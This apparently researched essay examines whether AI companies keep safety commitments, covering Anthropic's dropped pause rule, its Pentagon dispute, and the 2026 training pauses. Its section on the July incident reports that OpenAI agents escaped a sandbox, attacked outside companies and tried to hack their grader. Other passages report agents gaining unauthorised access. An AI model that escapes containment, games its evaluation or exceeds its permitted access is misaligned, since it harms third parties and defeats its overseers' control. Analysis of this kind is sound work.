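In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if progress stayed level only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic has rewritten the condition repeatedly within a few months, without any sign of bad faith, and it may well do so again as models get closer to meeting it.

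Even after dropping the rule, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company's promise to pause, or the lack of one, does not settle whether it will.

### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023 he helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is well informed but hardly neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

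Karnofsky says he wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause, he says, was never a main aim. On this view, a company's promise to pause was mostly a step towards a law that would bind everyone. He expected the policies to change a great deal, as most first attempts do, and he wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

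Karnofsky also argues that the rule damaged Anthropic's judgement. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed security that he thinks it could reach only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by taking a similarly drastic step. Everyone assessing a model knew this, which put pressure on them to find that it fell below the threshold.

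This is a serious problem for if-then commitments. People have more reason to misjudge whether the condition has been met when the promised action would be painful, and they can do so without lying if the evidence is ambiguous. The February finding on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how ambiguous the evidence was. It does not show that Anthropic got the answer wrong, and Karnofsky does not identify a model that Anthropic misjudged.

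The critics' main complaint is about what Anthropic's staff told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports AI safety work, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He recalls that they said this when he accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. They told him the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He exempts Karnofsky, whose account he found consistent. Other critics say people chose jobs partly because of the policy. Karnofsky replies that some of this is probably true, but that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

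In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sides with the critics and writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund are milder, saying that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression.

Anthropic's documents mostly support the critics on this point. The company called the policy unilateral in 2023 and rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky is probably right about what he intended, but he did not work at Anthropic when it made the promise. Outsiders in 2023 could only go by what the company wrote and its employees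 said.

The way Anthropic recruits makes the complaint more serious. Amodei writes that many people joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to name that practice to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It can work only if applicants believe the practices will last. Amodei does not say the pause rule was one of these practices, but it was an obvious candidate.

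### Which premise failed

A 2023 forecast that Anthropic would pause rested on five premises, and the one that failed most clearly was that the company's beliefs would last. Anthropic held in 2023 that a rival's dangerous model would not excuse a dangerous model of its own, but by 2026 it held that pausing on its own might make the world less safe.

The change could be an honest response to events. In 2023 governments seemed to be moving towards strong regulation, and a promise to go first makes more sense when others are likely to follow. Commercial pressure could also have caused the change, since the new conclusion allowed Anthropic to keep competing. People in that position can be persuaded by good arguments that they were unusually ready to hear. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, so sudden panic is an unlikely explanation.

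Anthropic was also struggling to tell how dangerous its models were. Its original policy relied on tests to give a clear answer, but by 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that better models are released before the results are ready.

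Sincerity is harder to judge because people at Anthropic seem to have meant different things. An employee who told Habryka that the rule bound the company may have fully believed it, while a colleague regarded the rule as a draft for legislators. A forecaster who hears a commitment from one person at a lab should ask whether the people with the authority to change it would describe it the same way.

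Anthropic had the power to pause, but its board could also change the policy after consulting the trust. The rule therefore bound the staff who ran the tests much more tightly than the company's leaders, who could release themselves from it.

Anthropic changed the rule before any real emergency, so nobody learned whether it would have kept its word in one. The hot-cold empathy gap explains little of this case, because Anthropic made the decision slowly, in writing, and apparently calmly. The negotiation experiments, in which people lowered their limits merely because they expected a tough opponent, fit better. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals raced ahead, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

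Preparing for a likely problem is also good planning, an excuse the negotiators didn't have. Critics answer that a company can stop being cautious. The exception was supposed to be justified because it kept a careful lab at the front, but a lab that keeps up with a careless rival by matching its speed is no longer careful.

### Escape clauses

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky had worried that responsible companies would follow such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed forward. He suggested that early, voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for cases where someone who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models.

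Anthropic had one by then or soon afterwards. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in version 2.0 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The footnote added that in that case Anthropic would also invest heavily in making the case to the US government for regulation. Habryka's informants seem not to have mentioned this provision. After October 2024, anyone who called the rule unconditional was mistaken.

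A clause like this can change a forecast more than any judgement about the company's honesty. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a careless rival will be close behind when a lab reaches a dangerous threshold, and that without such a rival the lab would keep its promise to pause 70% of the time. If the lab always uses the clause when it can, the chance of a pause is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. A reader who missed the footnote would have said 70%. These figures are invented, but the chance of a close rival could easily be as high as 80%, because the labs usually release competing models within months of each other.

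A promise with no escape clause is not automatically more believable. The lab that made it may have thought hard about rivals and decided it would stop anyway. Or it may not have thought about rivals at all, in which case it is likely to add the clause once it does. Anthropic's 2023 policy falls somewhere between the two, because the company had considered rivals and rejected them as an excuse, yet still widened the exception 13 months later.

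A well-written clause can also make a commitment harder to abandon. METR proposed in 2023 that a company using such a clause should have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. That announcement would be embarrassing and might prompt governments to act. Anthropic never used its clause. It replaced the policy while it still considered the risks from its models low, so it did not have to make such an announcement.

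Version 3.0 keeps a weaker form of this duty. If Anthropic goes ahead with dangerous models partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it has to publish that reasoning and describe what it has done to warn the public. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would alarm people as much as a pause would. They still prefer the new policy, because the old one's escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to claim its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

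Other companies have written similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When two competitors each have such a clause, either may be able to justify relaxing its requirements by citing the other's decision to do so.

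### Promises to a team, a summit and a president

OpenAI broke a simpler promise with less explanation. In July 2023 it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it anything close to 20%.

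The four years had not run out, and OpenAI never said how much computing power the team would get each year. But the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. As OpenAI bought more, that became a smaller share of the total, so the promise should have become easier to keep.

The team needed chips that other teams also wanted for products, and it apparently kept losing out to them. The failure involved no threshold, ambiguous test or careless foreign rival. A promise of this kind can fail without anyone deciding to break it, through a series of ordinary refusals that each look reasonable to the manager making them. The two researchers who fronted the announcement seem to have lacked the power to keep the promise, since they did not control the company's computing budget.

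In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was to set limits above which risks would be intolerable, and the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one a year after the deadline.

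A large minority of the companies failed to do even the easier part of the Seoul pledge, which was to publish a document. The pledge can also require a company to refuse to build something, which is harder, and it makes no exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic's version 3.0 is in tension with that requirement. However, the signatories also agreed that their approaches could evolve if they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic did explain.

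The broadest check on such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. It covers eight commitments, including testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. The paper grades all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scoring scheme based on the commitments.

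The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI came first with 83%, even though less than two years earlier it had failed to deliver the computing power it had promised, so it is risky to judge a company by a single promise. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. The scores therefore measure how far outsiders can confirm that the companies kept their word, and probably understate how often they did. The eight promises were also fairly undemanding. None required a company to stop training a model, so a forecaster can't use the average score as a base rate for keeping a promise to pause.

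### Is revising a rule the same as breaking it?

Anthropic's defenders have a good reply to the charge of bad faith. The company said in 2023 that the policy would change, and it set out a procedure for changing it. It followed that procedure, published the new text and gave its reasons. No one has shown that it trained a model that the rule then in force would have forbidden. OpenAI's computing pledge, by contrast, lapsed without an announcement, and outsiders learned the details from former staff and reporters.

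How well the reply works depends on whether the rule was an intention or a promise, since normally only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. If Anthropic only published a plan, its board was entitled to change it, but if the company made a promise to the public, or to employees who joined because of it, following its own amendment procedure does not settle whether it was free to change the rule. The company used the word "commitment" throughout, and its staff reportedly encouraged people to read the rule as a promise.

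Readers of the 2023 text should also have expected the procedure to bring mostly incremental updates, since Anthropic said so there and gave adding a safety level or adjusting the tests as examples. Removing the central promise was a different kind of change. Version 1.0 did describe a major loosening, but only for an emergency that nobody claims had occurred by February 2026.

The timing also weakens the defence. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within about two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing or something close to it. The rule, which had restricted the company relatively little until then, was about to restrict it a great deal. Changing it early was more honest than waiting for a model to reach a threshold, but a commitment that lasts only until it becomes hard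 to keep gives little protection in the situation people wanted it for.

For someone forecasting whether Anthropic will pause, revising a rule and breaking it lead to the same result, but a published revision gives earlier warning. A forecaster who read version 3.0 in February 2026 could lower her estimate that day, whereas someone relying on OpenAI's pledge had to wait for a leak. Legislators and employees can also use the earlier warning, if only to stop relying on the promise.

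It therefore helps to ask separately whether the rule will still be in force when the moment comes and, if it is, whether the company will follow it. Anthropic has a fairly good record of following its rules, with small lapses that it reported itself. Its record of keeping them in force is poor, since its most demanding promise lasted 29 months. Someone who looked only at compliance would have trusted the pause rule too much. Williams and Freund say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is one reason the change worried them less than it worried others.

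## When a government presses: limits on military and surveillance use

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy without the pause rule took effect. The same day, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), who gave him three days to abandon another commitment. Amodei refused, and the government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal agencies and military contractors. This is the closest a frontier lab has come so far to a decisive moment, with a written commitment, a deadline and a very large possible loss.

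### What Anthropic had ruled out

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the dispute. It sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for them, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place.

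The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use. So outsiders can tell whether Anthropic kept insisting on its terms, but not whether the military obeyed them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and had offered to help the department with research to make them more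 reliable. A forecaster should therefore expect Anthropic to drop the weapons limit, without breaking any promise, once it decides that its models are reliable enough.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

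Relations got worse after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, but Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Before the ultimatum, an unnamed official had already promised to "make sure they pay a price" (Axios, quoted in Scientific American).

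At the February meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential to it in the other. The day before the deadline, Amodei published his answer, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request", and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

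A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed the next week. Talks continued, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

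Within hours of the Friday announcements, Amodei wrote an angry message to his staff, which soon leaked. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new contract with the department "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". This looks like an ordinary case of someone writing in anger what he would not have written when calm. His position on the two limits didn't change, though. Anger at the government presumably made refusing easier, so the episode is weak evidence of how he would act if he feared losing the company.

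### In the courts

The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The department had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but by then nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the military had installed it.

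On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under this reading, the law could apply even if Anthropic had good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

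On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former officials (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. In September, it was already close to moving all its classified AI work elsewhere (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

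The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted, which affects how much of the harm to Anthropic came from the refusal itself. Lin thought officials might well have made a quiet deal, and that they punished Anthropic for arguing in public. Katsas and his colleague thought the department excluded the company for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential. If Lin is right, Anthropic's public defense of its commitment increased the penalty for keeping it, though it also made backing down more embarrassing.

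### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline. Altman wrote that human responsibility for the use of force and bans on domestic mass surveillance were among OpenAI's most important principles. He said the department agreed with these principles "and we put them into our agreement", according to techyes. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

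The contract is weaker than the list. It permits "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's directive on such weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban them. On surveillance, the original text excluded "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and otherwise relied on existing law, which Amodei had complained allows too much.

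OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. It supplies its models only through the cloud, so they cannot run on a drone, and it operates its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved. It also says the contract refers to the relevant laws as they stand today, so loosening those laws later would not loosen the limits. These protections are substantial, and OpenAI may be better able to notice a violation than Anthropic was. By the Washington court's reasoning, however, a supplier that can update the military's safety filters would also seem to pose some of the risk that got Anthropic excluded.

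The contract changed within days. OpenAI employees publicly questioned it and some ChatGPT users switched to Claude, which reached first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause barring the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause also covers personal data bought from companies, the example Amodei had given. The department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that nobody had formally signed the new language.

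Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. The additions answer some of them, although lawyers could still argue over the word "intentionally", and the published changes do not alter the weapons clause. It took a public backlash to move OpenAI closer to what its leaders had said, though the move is to their credit. Someone who had heard only that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines would have expected the two companies to respond similarly to the department's terms.

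### Two quieter reversals

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy had a much broader ban, which covered "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policy, saying it wanted to make it clearer. The new version dropped the general ban on military use but told users not to harm themselves or others, giving "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with a Pentagon research agency to secure open-source software. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defending against drones, and in June 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million.

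Google made its pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". A few months later it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit these principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications.

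In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue. The new text promised human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, explained the change in a blog post, saying that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. According to *Time*, when Hassabis and DeepMind's other leaders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a similar promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

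### Why one limit held

The pause rule belongs in the same comparison:

| Commitment | What the company did | Outside ultimatum? | Likely cost of keeping it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Kept them | Yes, with three days to answer | Up to $200 million directly, and perhaps billions in other sales |
| OpenAI's red lines of 2026 | Signed a contract with weaker wording, then tightened part of it | None known | A new defence contract |
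| OpenAI's ban on military use | Dropped it in 2024 | None known | Future defence contracts |
| Google's weapons pledge | Dropped it in 2025 | None known | Future defence contracts |
| Anthropic's pause rule | Dropped it in 2026 | None known | Possibly its place at the frontier |

Anthropic kept the only commitment it was openly threatened for keeping. An ultimatum may help a company hold firm, because giving way afterwards looks like surrender and everyone knows when it happened. OpenAI and Google chose when to change their policies, and did so by editing web pages. But this comparison has a selection problem, because if Anthropic had conceded privately in December, the public might never have heard of a threat. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and outsiders don't know whether any of them had limits that they quietly gave up.

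Anthropic's two limits differed from the other rules in being narrow. The company could do nearly everything the department wanted and still keep them, whereas a ban on all military use also excludes work like protecting hospital software from hackers. A company that wants to drop a broad ban can point to a sympathetic exception and then replace the whole rule. Being specific doesn't seem to have been enough to preserve a rule, since the pause rule was the most detailed and OpenAI's old ban was clear.

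The size of the threatened loss doesn't explain the pattern either. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries. Refusing also brought benefits. Amodei told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store. The Washington appeals court cited this in April as evidence that Anthropic had gained financially, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Amodei could not have counted on these benefits when he refused, but a company that recruits and sells on its reputation for safety could expect some reward for a public stand, and giving in would have hurt its standing with its own staff.

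OpenAI changed its contract in the spring of 2026, when staff and the public were watching closely and objected. Employees also pushed Google into its pledge in 2018, but their protests had much less effect seven years later. A commitment that depends on such pressure may therefore weaken as the people applying it lose interest or influence.

Five cases from three companies can't show which of these factors mattered. The commitment that survived was narrow, public, under open threat and good for the company's image, and no case has only one of those features. The cases also provide no base rate, since they are the ones that made the news. In four of the five, keeping the commitment meant turning down a customer, which is different from halting research.

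Anthropic's two cases are more useful together, because the same people decided both in the same week. The ultimatum probably didn't cause them to drop the pause rule, which Karnofsky had been working to change for a year. They justified dropping it partly by arguing that less careful rivals would carry on anyway. They refused to give way over the military contract, although they could have made the same argument there and OpenAI proved its premise correct by signing on the day of the deadline.

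They could defend treating the two differently. A company can refuse to take part in something wrong even if that doesn't prevent it, while the main purpose of a pause is to make the world safer. But to keep its limits, Anthropic only had to leave a new term unsigned, and turning down the contract left it free to train its next model. A pause would have interrupted that work. A forecaster who used the February refusal as evidence for "we would stop" would be relying on the easier case.

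## After an accident: the pauses and delays of 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted the training of their models more than once. Interrupting training is closer to what Amodei promised than turning down a military contract. None of the interruptions was a full stop, and most followed an accident. But both companies had recently said what they thought about slowing down, so a forecaster can compare their statements with their actions.

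### The July incident

OpenAI tests unreleased models in "sandboxes", computing environments meant to have no internet connection. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, thousands of its AI agents escaped one in July, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, shut it down and disclosed it the next day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs, and reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

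Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. People were alarmed mainly by the agents' behavior. Amodei writes that they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, thought the agents were chasing a score and did not see a longer-term scheme. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

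Altman called the July incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. The word fits Loewenstein's "visceral factors", though Altman presumably didn't have them in mind. In September he told Fortune that he had had "almost a decade" to get ready for this stage of AI, and he described the incident as OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. Nobody was hurt in the attack, but it apparently affected him more than years of thinking calmly about the danger.

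### OpenAI stops twice

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored some of this work under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to earn a reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn dates this pause to late July. OpenAI described it publicly on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

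By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model called Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have reached its Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company delayed Astra's release and voluntarily told the White House. On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, and that much of the research involving Astra would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard.

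OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the teams "are expected to pause the activity". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's wording implies that people have to start it. The experiments on orders and insults suggest that an automatic pause would be much more dependable than one that an engineer has to start.

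OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra only briefly. According to Fortune, the model launched on 3 September, less than four weeks after the finding.

On 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. This incident was far milder, but the safeguards OpenAI announced in August had not prevented it. On 25 September the company disclosed the incident and said it had again stopped training its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads work at OpenAI on the risks of self-improving AI, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", meaning staff could not run those models at all. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

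Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which counts the pause from the day of the incident. Some reports at the time dated the decision to pause to 25 September, which would make the pause six days long, but Carroll's word "remains" suggests that it began earlier.

OpenAI kept releasing products. Four days after announcing the second pause, it launched another model that it rated critical for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), from the French site Le Recul. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. These releases may be consistent with the pause, since the escapes involved models under development, which may not have completed their safety training, and a finished model may be easier to control. But someone who heard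 only that OpenAI had paused would probably have expected a gap in its releases.

The second pause also tested some of the company's statements within days. OpenAI had said it would stay paused until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap in its network controls and had attacked its own defences to look for others. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments and reports that OpenAI used its strongest models to try to break out of them. By its own account, OpenAI did the work it had promised, but outsiders could not read that account until three weeks after training had restarted.

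In mid-September, Altman said that OpenAI should not train or deploy models without a credible safety case. On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set a lower standard, calling for "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. It treated full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework. OpenAI resumed training three days later, sooner than a forecaster who had taken Altman literally would have predicted.

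### Anthropic's summer

OpenAI paused training on its own less than two months after both companies made public statements in early June. Those statements might have suggested that Anthropic would pause first. On 4 June Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

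On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if staff followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

Anthropic had accidents too. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute and kept treating its surroundings as a simulation despite evidence that they were real. Around 1 September, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July.

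Nolan gives no starting date for that pause. If it began soon after the incidents, some of Anthropic's training had stopped or had only just restarted when the company told the public that it didn't need to pause. The August statement and the pause can be reconciled, because Anthropic was assuming in the statement that its safeguards were working, and it may have used the pause to improve them. Even so, the statement would have been a poor guide to what Anthropic was doing that month.

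### 12 September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. Over the next nine hours, the leaders of three rival companies endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He had signed a 2023 open letter asking labs to pause, but had stayed out of the industry's own joint calls for a slowdown. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though "the details need working through".

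Nobody had made a joint promise to slow down, though these endorsements sounded like one. Amodei argues in his essay that the industry must improve its models more slowly, but Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting embedded evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress had to wait for coordination between companies. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman favoured independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Musk's three words did not mention anything he would do himself. Hassabis had given up running Google DeepMind five weeks earlier, so he could no longer decide its pace.

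That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies.

### What each company did next

Anthropic went further than its September promise. On 30 November Amodei revealed that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his statement. The delay was to last at least six weeks, "from November to January", mainly so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected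 incident had prompted it. According to Lotz, he also said that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

Anthropic's delay is the most impressive of the year's delays because the company undertook it alone and, by its own account, without an accident. It is also hard to check, because outsiders didn't know when Anthropic had planned to start, so they can't measure how long the delay is, and they don't know what the company did with the computers in the meantime. The delay was still under way in early December, so part of it was only a statement of what Anthropic intended to do.

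The same day, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This commitment is weaker, because its researchers can go on using the previous model. If the company finished a new frontier model every three months, it couldn't use its best model for this work about 15% of the time. Its research would slow by less than that, unless the older model was useless.

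Google showed no sign of slowing its releases. The independent tester Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, launched on 18 November, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*), so all four came out after Hassabis endorsed pacing. These frequent releases don't prove that Google was training faster, because one round of training can yield several products. But anyone who had expected Hassabis's endorsement to slow the company's releases would have been wrong.

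The main interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic were these:

| Company | What it held back | When | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | From late July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Release of Astra | 7 August to early September | Under four weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | No length announced |
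| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Disclosed around 1 September | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

On a single day, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all backed pacing. Anthropic then delayed its next model, OpenAI paused after another accident and then resumed, and Google released models faster. The endorsements were therefore of little use in predicting which company would slow down.

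### More cautious than they had said

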